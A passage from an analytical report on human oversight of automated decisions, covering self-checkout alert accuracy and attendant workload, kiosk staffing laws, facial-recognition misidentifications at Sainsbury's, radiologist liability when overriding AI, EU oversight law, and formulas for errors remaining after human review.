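| Missed-scan detection | Losses fell by 9% |
| Extra training for attendants | Store losses fell by 0.23 percentage points; attendants responded to alerts 30% faster |

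A success rate of more than 80% for prompts is compatible with a 9% fall in losses from missed-scan detection, because a prompt can only help if the system notices the missed scan, and it does nothing about walkaways or ordinary shoplifting. The success rate also doesn't mean that 80% of missed scans are honest mistakes, since a thief who has just watched a replay of an unscanned item going into the bag has good reason to scan it.

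The result for exit gates is surprisingly large. It would more than reverse the 0.26-point average increase in losses from installing self-checkout. The retailer may already have had unusually high losses, or the gates may also have stopped shoplifters who never used a kiosk. One retailer's results can't show which explanation is right. The training result is almost as large as the average increase and deserves similar caution. Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026) notes that the loss report calls for more rigorous measurement of self-checkout losses.

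### Why attendants see mostly false alerts

Suppose customers make 1,000 transactions at a group of kiosks and miss a scan in 30 of them, a rate within the loss report's range. The detector catches 80% of these, or 24, and raises a false alert in 4% of the other 970, or about 39. Both detector rates are invented. Of the 63 alerts, 24 (38%) are correct.

The attendant's alerts are much less accurate than the customer prompts. If customers correct 80% of the 24 real missed scans after a prompt, about 5 are left. Customers can't correct the 39 false alerts because there is no missed scan to fix. If all of those go to the attendant, the attendant handles 44 alerts, of which only 11% are right. The prompts work well, but because they remove most of the correct alerts, the attendant has less reason to take the rest seriously.

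A detector with fewer false alerts changes this a great deal:

| False alerts per 100 correct transactions | All alerts | Share that are right | Alerts that reach the attendant | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 | 38% | 44 | 11% |
| 1 | 34 | 71% | 15 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 83% | 10 | 50% |

The proportion of alerts that are correct also depends on how often customers miss a scan. With the detector in the first row, only 4% of alerts would be correct in a store where 1% of transactions have a missed scan. At the loss report's upper figure of 4.8%, alerts would be correct 17% of the time. If a chain sets the same sensitivity everywhere, the stores where missed scans are rarest will therefore have the highest proportion of false alerts.

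A store should also check what a supplier means by an 80% correction rate. If customers corrected a real mistake after 80% of *all* prompts, at most 20% of prompts could be false, which would require a detector like the one in the bottom row. If the rate covers only real missed scans, it doesn't measure how many alerts are false. Everseen advertises that its prompts clear over 80% of "non-scan events" without staff, which sounds like the second meaning.

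If a missed scan costs €2.50, the attendant's visits cost slightly more than they recover. An attendant who earns €18 an hour and spends a minute on each alert costs the store about €13 for the 44 alerts in the first row, and recovers at most €12. (The earlier kiosk example assumed that a missed scan costs $8, which made checking look much more worthwhile.) Customers recover about €48 without the attendant's help, but some may do so only because they expect an attendant to come over if they don't, so the store can't just stop sending one.

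A kiosk could call the attendant less often by letting customers dismiss a prompt for a cheap item, and calling only for an expensive item or a customer who dismisses several prompts in a row. Some people would take cheap items, such as tuna, without paying. But most of the 39 customers who had done nothing wrong could leave without waiting, and the attendant would have more time for walkaways, which cost far more.

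### What attendants say about the work

The criminologist Adrian Beck surveyed 6,170 attendants at nine large retailers in Europe, the United States and Australia for another ECR Retail Loss study, *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022). Fifty-nine percent usually worked alone, and 38% of those had seven or more kiosks to watch.

Beck asked self-checkout attendants whether they could monitor all the kiosks they were given. 37% said they could, 38% said they could when it wasn't busy, and 25% said they couldn't. Among attendants with one to four kiosks, 47% said they could monitor them all, compared with 26% of those with nine or more.

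Most attendants didn't feel able to cope even with four kiosks or fewer, so the number of kiosks is only part of the problem. Training made about as much difference as the number of kiosks. Of trained attendants, 42% said they could cope, compared with 24% of those who hadn't been trained or weren't sure if they had. The figure was 53% among those trained for a day or more, but over a third of trained attendants had received only an hour or so. Stores that train their staff well may also run their checkouts better in other ways, so training may not account for the whole difference.

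The survey is limited because one retailer supplied half of the responses, the retailers volunteered to take part, and Everseen helped to fund the research. More importantly for a designer, Beck measured whether attendants felt able to cope, but not how many missed scans they caught. How well attendants feel they are coping might not predict how many they catch.

Much of the attendants' work is unrelated to suspected missed scans. Age checks came up many times an hour for 62% of them, and removing security tags for 59%. Asked to rank their duties, 55% put helping shoppers first, 27% responding to alerts, and only 18% preventing misuse, which is the duty a store depends on if it relies on attendants to catch errors.

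Alerts from the scales were almost as common, and 56% of attendants dealt with them many times an hour. Attendants rated weight checks among the least useful technologies for preventing losses, although more than three-quarters considered them effective. By contrast, managers surveyed at 93 retailers for ECR Retail Loss' *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2022) rated weight checks the most effective control for fixed kiosks. Most of these managers worked in loss prevention, so they would see the stock a scale saves, while attendants deal with the false alarms, and a fair assessment of an alert would count both.

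For *Pseudo-Automation* (2025), Moradi, Levy and Cheyre interviewed 22 current and former American cashiers about their work. At an ordinary checkout, the cashiers served one customer at a time and followed a routine. At self-checkout, they faced several customers at once, and nearly every conversation began with a problem. "I can only be with one customer at a time," one cashier said. Another said that moving a bag could set off the scale and stop the transaction.

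One cashier described groups of thieves in which one person sets off an alert on purpose to draw the attendant to that kiosk while another steals at a different one. A more sensitive detector makes this tactic easier because its alerts are easier to trigger.

The cashiers also disliked having to police the people they were supposed to help. Moradi and colleagues report that cashiers coped by blaming the machine for the interruption, or by offering extra help as an excuse to look more closely at what a customer was doing. Both are sensible ways to handle an alert that is usually wrong, since they let the attendant check a basket without accusing anyone. Stores could also write prompts that avoid accusing customers, like Tesco's message, which doesn't mention theft.

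The 22 interviews can show what happens at self-checkout, but not how often. The researchers recruited some of the cashiers through an online forum called "retailhell" and others through advertising, and noticed no meaningful differences between the two groups. Not all the cashiers hated the job. Several found it easier than an ordinary checkout, and some were bored when the shop was quiet.

Larger surveys suggest that understaffing makes the conflict worse. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024) used surveys of American service workers and found that 29% of those in workplaces with self-checkout said there were always too few staff, compared with 23% elsewhere. In workplaces that were always short of staff, 25% of workers said customers often or always bullied them, compared with 11% in other workplaces. The figures adjust for pay, age and other differences between workers,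 but they can't show that kiosks cause understaffing, because stores that struggle to hire cashiers may install kiosks for that reason.

### How many kiosks one person can watch

A simple queue shows why a few more kiosks can make an attendant's job unmanageable. Suppose calls for help arrive at random, and the attendant takes one minute on average to deal with each, with some calls much longer than others. The standard formula for one attendant is:

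**average wait = average length of a call × share of time busy ÷ share of time free**

When an attendant is busy 50% of the time, customers wait one minute on average. At 75%, they wait three minutes. The attendant does only 50% more work, but the wait triples because each new call is more likely to arrive while others are already waiting.

To turn this into a number of kiosks, suppose each kiosk serves 30 customers an hour and 5 of those customers need help for any reason, including age checks.

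| Kiosks per attendant | Calls per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 25% | 20 seconds |
| 6 | 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 9 | 45 | 75% | 3 minutes |
| 11 | 55 | 92% | 11 minutes |

The last row is exaggerated, because nobody else can use a frozen kiosk while a customer is stuck at it, so new calls come in more slowly. The results also depend heavily on how often customers need help. Everseen quotes the loss report as finding one extra call to staff for every ten extra transactions. At that rate, nine kiosks would produce 27 calls an hour, and customers would wait about 50 seconds. A store needs to count its own calls, preferably during its busiest hour, before choosing a number of kiosks. An average over the whole day would hide the problem, since 38% of attendants can cope only when it isn't busy.

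Better alerts can shorten waits as much as extra staff can. If the store with nine kiosks used a detector that raised false alerts in 1% of correct transactions instead of 4%, the attendant would have about 8 fewer calls an hour, and the average wait would fall from 3 minutes to about 1.6. To get the same result with the old detector, the store would have to have the attendant cover one or two fewer kiosks.

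Attendants can also shorten the queue by checking less carefully. If the attendant with nine kiosks clears each alert in 30 seconds instead of a minute, the average wait falls from three minutes to 18 seconds. Customers and managers will notice the shorter queue, but probably not the missed scans that the attendant let through. When most alerts are false, clearing them without looking is usually right as well as quick. Clearing alerts without looking differs from automation bias, in which people trust the machine too much, but both let missed scans through.

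A store with two groups of nine kiosks, each with its own attendant, can shorten waits without hiring anyone by having the attendants share all 18 kiosks. If each call goes to whoever is free, the average wait falls from 3 minutes to about 1.3. Someone who sets off an alert to distract one attendant would also have to avoid the other. This depends on the layout, since attendants can't share kiosks at opposite ends of the store.

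The formula covers only customers who ask for help or trigger an alert. In the example of 1,000 transactions, the detector also failed to flag 6 missed scans, and nobody will find those unless the attendant has time to look around. An attendant with nine kiosks has a quarter of the hour for this.

Random checks can also find unscanned items, but small checks miss many of them. ECR Retail Loss describes systems for customers who scan with a handheld device, in which an attendant might rescan 5 items from a trolley of 30. If the customer failed to scan one item and the attendant chooses at random, the chance of finding it is one in six. With two unscanned items, the chance of finding at least one is only 31%. The attendant will clear most of these trolleys and may wrongly conclude that the customers scanned everything.

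### Laws on staffing

Some American governments now limit how many self-checkout kiosks one employee can oversee. Long Beach, California, was the first, in September 2025. Derek Smith of the grocery workers' union told LAist that some employees had been overseeing five or six kiosks each (*Long Beach first in nation to impose new check-out lane rules*). The city council first considered requiring one employee for every two kiosks, according to the City of Long Beach's *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow-Up* (2025), but settled on one for every three.

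Rhode Island followed with the first statewide law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) also uses a ratio of one to three, but it requires one *staffed checkout lane* for every three kiosks in operation. It doesn't limit how many kiosks one employee may watch.

| | Long Beach | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|
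| Kiosks per supervising employee | At most 3 | No limit |
| Staffed lanes | At least 1 | At least 1 for every 3 kiosks |
| Other work while supervising | None that interferes | None |
| Minimum for a store with 12 kiosks | 4 employees watching kiosks and 1 staffed lane | 4 staffed lanes |

California Workplace Law Blog's *City of Long Beach Staffing for Self-Check-Out Ordinance Takes Effect September 21* (2025) and CalChamber's *Long Beach Adopts Self-Checkout Staffing Ordinance* describe Long Beach's rules for staffing self-checkout. Managers can't count toward the required number of staff, according to Littler's *Checkout Checkmate*.

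If the Rhode Island store has one person watching its 12 kiosks, both stores need five employees at the checkouts, but they use them differently. In the queue example, 12 kiosks produce 60 one-minute calls an hour. The four employees watching kiosks in Long Beach would each be busy a quarter of the time and customers would rarely wait, while the single employee in Rhode Island would be busy the whole time. The real difference would be smaller, because the extra cashier lanes in Rhode Island would draw customers away from the kiosks. Still, the Rhode Island rule mainly protects the choice of a human cashier, while the Long Beach rule regulates the oversight of the machines.

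Rhode Island's ban on other duties helps with oversight because it stops a store from asking a cashier to watch kiosks while serving a queue. The staffed-lane ratio doesn't apply before 8 a.m. or after 8 p.m., but the text doesn't exempt those hours from the ban. Penalties are fairly light. A first violation brings a warning, and later fines equal four hours of a clerk's wages per day, up to $500. Long Beach's fines start at $100 per employee per day and rise to $1,000, according to California Employment Law Report's *Long Beach Cracks Down on Self-Checkout* (2025).

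Long Beach also reduces the number of calls. Customers can't use a kiosk to buy more than 15 items, anything that requires proof of age, or products that the store keeps locked up. Age checks are the most frequent interruption in the ECR survey, so the age restriction alone could save attendants a lot of time.

The first results appear in a city memo from August 2026. The Long Beach Post (2026) reports that officials interviewed managers and company representatives from 13 affected stores. Ten had closed their self-checkout lanes completely, and the other three had restricted them. Retailers complained of longer queues, confusion over which items customers may scan, and the risk of lawsuits. Some said the rules might affect whether they open more stores in the city. Union representatives said the law had reduced their members' workload and made stores safer.

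We can't tell from the memo whether having one person for every three kiosks improves oversight, because most of the stores no longer have kiosks. The Post's account also has no measurements of theft or waiting times. Employment lawyers at California Employment Law Report had warned that the city was "effectively regulating automation out of existence", and ten stores did close their kiosks. But they had several reasons to do so, including the item limit and the fines, so the ratio may not have been decisive.

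Wages probably played a part. At $18 an hour, an attendant who watches three kiosks, each serving 30 customers an hour, costs 20 cents per customer, compared with 60 cents for a cashier who serves 30 people an hour. If each kiosk serves only 10 customers an hour, the attendant also costs 60 cents per customer, and the kiosks save nothing. A fixed ratio therefore costs the most per customer in quiet stores and during quiet hours, when one person could easily watch more than three kiosks.

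A law could instead limit how long customers wait for help, or how much of each hour an attendant spends on calls. Either limit would adapt to the number of customers and reward stores for reducing false alerts. However, an inspector can count kiosks and employees in a few seconds, whereas checking waiting times requires records that the store would keep. A limit on waiting times would also encourage attendants to clear alerts without looking.

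Other cities have copied Long Beach's rules without waiting for the results. *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026) reports that Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, also in California, adopted almost identical rules in 2026. But Costa Mesa's council will review the effects in 2027 (City of Costa Mesa, *Self-Checkout Ordinance*, 2026).

### The people behind Just Walk Out

Amazon tried to remove the checkout altogether. In shops with its Just Walk Out system, which have no kiosks or checkout attendants, cameras and sensors track what each customer picks up, and Amazon charges the customer's account after they leave.

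In 2024 the news site The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India had reviewed roughly 70% of the transactions in Amazon's system in 2022. Moradi and colleagues recount that Amazon denied relying on people to watch shoppers remotely and said the workers were labelling data, as people do for many AI systems. TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026) states that Amazon admitted passing the work to remote cashiers, which doesn't match that denial.

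The two accounts differ on whether the workers' decisions affected customers' bills or only the model. If a bill waited for a worker to confirm what was in the bag, the worker was in the loop for that sale, and the shop had moved its cashiers' work to India. If the workers labelled the video only to improve the model, the system had charged the customer autonomously. The 70% figure doesn't show which account is right, because a company could review that many transactions for either purpose. Knowing how often a worker's answer changed a bill would help.

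Remote review has some advantages over an attendant. No customer is waiting at a frozen screen, so a reviewer can take an extra minute over a difficult case. A single team can also cover many shops, which evens out the busy periods. But a remote reviewer has only the recording, while an attendant can ask a customer whether the tuna scanned, or look in the bag.

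## Giving the reviewer power and responsibility to disagree

A reviewer who notices an error still has to act on it. Attendants, radiologists and security guards work under rules they didn't write, and those rules can make it much easier to agree with the machine than to overrule it.

### What a real override needs

To overrule an AI system in practice, a reviewer needs the authority to stop the action, enough time, information the system lacks, and protection from penalties for disagreeing. Managers can take away any of these without removing the reviewer, often while pursuing another goal.

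A reviewer's power to disagree depends partly on timing. Suppose a system acts unless someone objects within ten minutes, but each case waits fifteen minutes in the queue. The system will have acted on every case before the reviewer opens it, so the reviewer can't object in time despite having the right to.

Targets can leave reviewers enough time to agree with the software but too little to disagree. Suppose a radiologist needs 40 seconds to read a scan and agree with the software. Disagreeing takes an extra 200 seconds, because the radiologist has to find earlier scans, write down reasons and perhaps phone a colleague. Suppose also that the software is wrong on 10% of scans and the radiologist notices every error.

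| Target per hour | Minutes left for disagreeing | Errors by the software | Errors the radiologist has time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 scans | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| 75 scans | 10 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 90 scans | 0 | 9 | 0 |

If the target rises by half, the radiologist still looks at every scan and signs every report but has no time to override the software. A manager would see more scans read and fewer disagreements, and might conclude that the software had improved. Staffing laws, such as Long Beach's limit on kiosks, protect a reviewer's time but not the other three conditions.

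Hourly case quotas also discourage reviewers from getting information the system lacks, because phoning a claimant or asking a shopper to open a bag takes longer than deciding from what's on the screen.

A penalty for disagreeing can be as small as a form that reviewers fill in only when they override the system. Grading reviewers on how often they match the system is worse, because a reviewer who corrects its errors then scores lower than one who approves them. A quota for overrides would be no better, because reviewers would overturn correct decisions to meet it.

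### The wrong shopper at Sainsbury's

Sainsbury's, Britain's second-largest supermarket chain, uses facial recognition software from Facewatch. The software compares shoppers' faces with a watchlist of people whom shops have reported for theft, violence or abuse. If it finds a match, it alerts staff, who have to check the match before they act. The software can't eject anyone itself, so the staff are in the loop.

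On 27 January 2026, Warren Rajah, a data strategist, was shopping at his local Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London. Three employees approached him and asked whether he shopped there regularly, according to Pavlyuk in *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender*. One of them looked back and forth between Rajah and a phone in her hand, then nodded to her colleagues. They told him to leave his shopping and escorted him out.

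When Rajah asked why, staff pointed to a poster about facial recognition and told him to contact Facewatch. He had to send the company a photo of himself and a copy of his passport. Facewatch told him he wasn't on its database and that it had played no part in staff approaching him. It sent him back to Sainsbury's, which apologised and offered a £75 voucher. The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error* reports that the software had flagged someone else who was in the store at the time.

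Both companies blamed human error. Sainsbury's told Asian Trader (*Debate heats up over facial tech as innocent shopper left humiliated*) that the problem was "the wrong person being approached in store", not the technology. It added that the system is 99.98% accurate, that trained managers review every match, and that staff were getting more training. The companies seem to be right about the immediate cause, since the alert was correct and Rajah's face hadn't triggered it.

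But the software's accuracy doesn't show how well staff can find the flagged person in a crowded shop. Suppose there are 150 shoppers, including the person in the alert, and an employee would mistake 2% of the others for the person in the photo. About three innocent shoppers would then look like a match. An employee who walks the aisles until somebody matches is more likely to stop at one of them than at the right person.

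A designer could make this search easier with an alert that shows what the flagged person is wearing that day and where a camera last saw them. Staff could also listen to the customer. Rajah was a regular at the branch, which didn't prove innocence but was a reason to look again.

The consequences of the two possible mistakes probably pushed staff the other way. The store gave an innocent man an apology and £75 after ejecting him, whereas leaving a violent offender alone could end with an injured colleague. Pavlyuk cites a union survey in which 48% of shop workers said a customer had threatened them and 9% said one had assaulted them. Sainsbury's reports that logged incidents of theft, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% in its trial stores, and that 92% of offenders didn't come back. The trial covered only two stores, and some of those offenders might have stayed away anyway,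 but a chain with these problems has a good reason to want such a system.

Similar mistakes happened at least three more times that year. On 6 August, Matt Arnold was at a self-checkout in East Dulwich, waiting for an employee to approve his alcohol purchase, when two managers told him to leave. He had already scanned his shopping and his loyalty card. "A shoplifter does not walk around with that much shopping," he said later, as quoted in Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*. A reviewer is there to supply this kind of context. The managers could see his trolley, which the face-matching software did not take into account.

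Facewatch switched off alerts to the East Dulwich store while Sainsbury's investigated, but the same mistake then happened elsewhere. Staff wrongly told Oleh Sinkevych to leave a branch in Canada Water on 24 October and refused to say why. On 7 November, guards in Bromley escorted out Monia Indge, a former teacher with terminal cancer, after an employee confused her with someone in an alert. Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reports that Sainsbury's took ten days to apologise to her.

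Four known cases aren't enough to tell how often staff pick the wrong person, because nobody has published the number of alerts and some customers presumably never complain. Sainsbury's also expanded the system from seven stores when staff ejected Rajah to 55 by August, and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*. More stores would produce more mistakes even if staff checked as carefully as before.

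Comparing faces can't catch every kind of error, either. In November 2025 staff at a B&M store in Cardiff put an innocent man, Byron Long, on the watchlist by mistake. An employee who compared Long's face with the photo in an alert would correctly find that they matched. To catch this error, the employee would need to see the evidence for putting him on the list.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a whole automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

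One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A pressure valve opened as designed, then jammed, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The automatic system correctly started the emergency pumps, but the operators concluded that there was too much water and shut them off, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

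The operators used their authority to override the machine, with terrible results, because the control room gave them the wrong information. Elish accepts that their actions made the accident worse, but objects to ending the explanation there, as a front-page headline did in blaming the accident "primarily on human error". Managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and the operators were relying on a control room that other people had designed.

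Sainsbury's is a less clear example. The employee with the phone had real control, since nothing would have happened to Rajah without her nod. It is accurate to call this a human error, because he could have finished his shopping if she had compared the faces properly.

It is also incomplete, because a shop worker doesn't decide how alerts look, how much training staff get, or whether staff have to explain themselves to customers. A reporter who visited a Sainsbury's in south London found that its security staff knew little about how the system worked, according to Tech Times UK's *'I Was Scared To Go Into a Shop'* (2026). When employees in four stores make similar mistakes within ten months, the process they share is a more likely cause than individual carelessness, and only the companies can change that process.

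Facewatch has moved some way towards this view. In January it attributed the error to a member of staff. In November, after the cases in Canada Water and Bromley, it again said the software had flagged the right people, but it also said of the human check, "we share responsibility for making sure it works every time".

### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees

Radiologists have far more authority than shop staff, but they may face worse consequences for using it. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested this with *mock jurors*, members of the public who read about an invented lawsuit and decide who should win.

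Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study whose first experiment had more than 1,300 participants and two cases, one of them about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Participants considered the radiologist more culpable if AI had found the problem. Bernstein thinks missing something AI found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

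A second experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects perceived liability. The 282 participants read about a patient who suffered permanent brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards. The diagnosis and the harm were the same in both.

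| What the radiologist did | Participants who said the radiologist failed in their duty of care |
|---|---|
| Read the scan once, with the AI's flag | Nearly 75% |
| Read the scan before and after seeing the flag | 53% |

If the two groups were the same size, the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. That is a large effect for a procedural change that made no difference to the patient. But reading twice is only a partial defence, since more than half of the participants still found against the radiologist.

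Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice will take longer. The procedure may also lead radiologists to ignore more correct flags, as it did in the experiment with veterinary radiologists.

These percentages don't predict verdicts, because real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. They can still affect what radiologists do, because the fear of a lawsuit is enough to make a radiologist practise defensively. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks radiologists feel pressure to go along with the software, since a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then suffer anxiety and undergo unnecessary tests.

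Legal costs for missing a cancer that the AI flagged could change a radiologist's decision, as the earlier mammogram figures show. Suppose software flags 1,000 women, and the radiologist believes that about 8 of them have cancer but can't tell which. Recalling all of them means 992 needless recalls at $500 each, or $496,000. Clearing all of them means 8 missed cancers at $50,000 each, or $400,000, so clearing them is better on these figures. If each missed cancer also carries an expected $20,000 in legal costs because the AI had flagged it, clearing them costs $560,000, and the radiologist recalls everyone. In practice the pressure to recall is stronger, because the radiologist doesn't pay for the needless recalls.

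Mock jurors were also less likely to hold a radiologist liable when the AI had made the same mistake. This gives radiologists a legal incentive to agree with the AI whether or not it flags a scan. They have less legal reason to search unflagged scans carefully, because if they overlook a cancer, they can point out that the software missed it too.

Jurors blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the AI is wrong. If only 8% of a product's flags are right, dismissing one looks much less reckless. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason, as well as a medical one, to record how often their software's flags are wrong.

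### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body, and systems that identify people from a distance by their faces. Cameras that look for missed scans at a kiosk aren't on the list. A company that supplies a high-risk system has to design it so that the people overseeing it can:

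- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unusually
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output"
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Together the two articles cover authority and information fairly well, but they don't set a minimum time per case or protect a reviewer from blame. A court might read some of this into the word "support".

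The wording on automation bias is weak because awareness is only a partial defence, and a supplier could meet the requirement with a paragraph in the manual. In experiments by Skitka and colleagues, training didn't reduce omission errors.

The Act is stricter for facial recognition, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act doesn't apply in Britain, but Rajah's case shows why separate checks matter. Three employees were present, and as far as he could tell, only one compared the faces. A second comparison might have saved him if both employees had compared the photo with Rajah himself and not just with the camera image.

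These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as facial recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. When the exception is for a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

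The GDPR restricts some decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does nothing. Regulators and courts have tried to prevent this. European data protection authorities don't count a token gesture as human involvement, and expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if lenders rely heavily on that score. Britain's version of the GDPR, as amended by a 2025 law, defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement".

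None of this would have helped Rajah, because the mistake was in the human part of the decision. His right to ask a company what data it holds about him did help, and that right applies whether or not a person made the decision. Even then, he learned only that Facewatch held no data about him.

In radiology, the rules mostly settle who is responsible. In the US, hospitals that treat Medicare patients must have reports signed by the radiologist or other practitioner who interpreted the scan, and mammography reports must name the physician who read the images. EU radiation rules make a practitioner clinically responsible for every medical X-ray, including evaluating the result. How far these rules allow software such as ChestLink, which reports some normal X-rays by itself, depends partly on national law. A signature identifies who will answer for a mistake, but it doesn't show whether that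 person had more than a few seconds to prevent it.

### Oversight as reassurance

Sainsbury's website puts the 99.98% figure next to a promise that trained staff review every alert. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn about promises like this in *Humanwashing*. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", means mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safe without explaining what that person does or achieves.

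Wilson and colleagues blame the word "loop" for some of the confusion. In the remote-controlled machines that engineers studied in the 1970s, there was a real loop, because sensors sent information to the operator, who sent instructions back. In everyday speech, someone who is "in the loop" merely receives information and usually doesn't have to act. A company can therefore say that someone who only gets notifications is "in the loop", which suggests that they can control the system.

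They recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. For Sainsbury's, that would mean asking how many wrong matches staff reject and how often they approach the wrong shopper. This is a good test, but it doesn't require giving up the phrase "human in the loop". If the phrase means that nothing happens until a person approves it, anyone can check whether the claim is true, though that wouldn't show whether the approval is useful.

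*Humanwashing* also cites a review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was largest where the AI was better than the person, and Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That doesn't follow, because a combination can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone. If a radiologist is right 80% of the time, the AI 90% and the two together 86%, a hospital that moves from unaided radiologists to the combination has improved its diagnoses, even if it could have improved them more.

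*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence mostly shows they can't. The policies also cause harm by making it acceptable for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, since a person will supposedly catch its errors, and by letting the agency blame that person afterwards.

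If a law had required an investigator to look at every fraud case, Michigan could have complied and kept its system. But even in the penalty cases that went to an investigator, the state later reversed 44% of the findings.

One reply is that imperfect review is better than none. If reviewers catch half of a system's errors, an oversight rule halves the harm the system does. Green argues that the rule may also affect how many systems agencies adopt. If twice as many agencies adopt a system because of the rule, the total harm is the same as without it. This is the main point of disagreement, and it is hard to settle because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected if it couldn't promise human review.

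Another reply is that Green's evidence doesn't cover every reviewer. In the European screening trials, radiologists working with AI detected more cancers than those working without it, without a large rise in false alarms. A specialist with years of training, the original image and the patient's history is in a much better position to oversee an algorithm than an official who sees a risk score. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule, but it is a reasonable assumption about any particular system until someone has tested it.

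Crootof and colleagues share many of Green's worries but draw a milder conclusion. They want lawmakers to decide the reviewer's role, then regulate the person and the machine together so that the person can fulfil it. The AI Act does part of this by requiring reviewers to have competence and authority, but it still lets an organisation start using a system without showing that its reviewers catch errors.

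Green would reverse that order for government agencies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine the case before the agency went ahead. This would slow down useful systems as well as bad ones. A similar rule for supermarkets would have required Sainsbury's to find out how often its managers approach the wrong shopper while the cameras were in seven stores, before it expanded to 200.

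## Testing whether the review catches errors and keeping reviewers skilled

Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. To do that, an organisation has to count both the AI errors that its reviewers correct and the correct AI answers that they change to wrong ones.

### How many errors are left after review

A reviewer's *wrongful override rate* is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. Together with the catch rate, it determines how many errors remain:

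**final error rate = AI error rate × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − AI error rate) × wrongful override rate**

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and the reviewer catches 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 20 of them and leaves 30, but also introduces 19 new errors in the 950 cases that the AI got right. The total is now 49 errors, so reviewing all 1,000 cases has reduced the error rate only from 5% to 4.9%.

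The same reviewer can be useful with one system and harmful with another:

| AI error rate | Errors per 1,000 cases without review | Errors per 1,000 cases with review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 136 |
| 10% | 100 | 78 |
| 5% | 50 | 49 |
| 1% | 10 | 26 |

If a hospital upgrades from the third system to the fourth and keeps its review step, errors will fall from 49 to 26. The hospital may credit the reviewers for the drop, even though the fourth system would produce only 10 errors without them.

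A manager can also use the formula to compare improvements. With the 5% system, raising the catch rate from 40% to 60% leaves 39 errors, and halving the wrongful overrides leaves about 40. Asking for a second opinion on every override could reduce the wrongful ones, but it makes disagreeing with the system harder and may lower the catch rate.

A simple count of errors treats them all as equally bad. If the 20 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 19 new ones were needless recalls, the review prevented $1 million of harm and caused $9,500, using the earlier costs of $50,000 per missed cancer and $500 per needless recall. A hospital should therefore count the two types of error separately.

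### The person, the AI and the two together

The formula compares reviewed AI with unreviewed AI, but the person might do better with no AI at all. An organisation has to measure all three arrangements. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks, with these results:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
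|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Comparing only people with and without AI would make both combinations look successful, but the middle column shows that the AI was better at spotting fake reviews without people. Comparing only the AI with and without people would show that the bird-watchers improved on the AI's results, but would miss that the AI helped them too.

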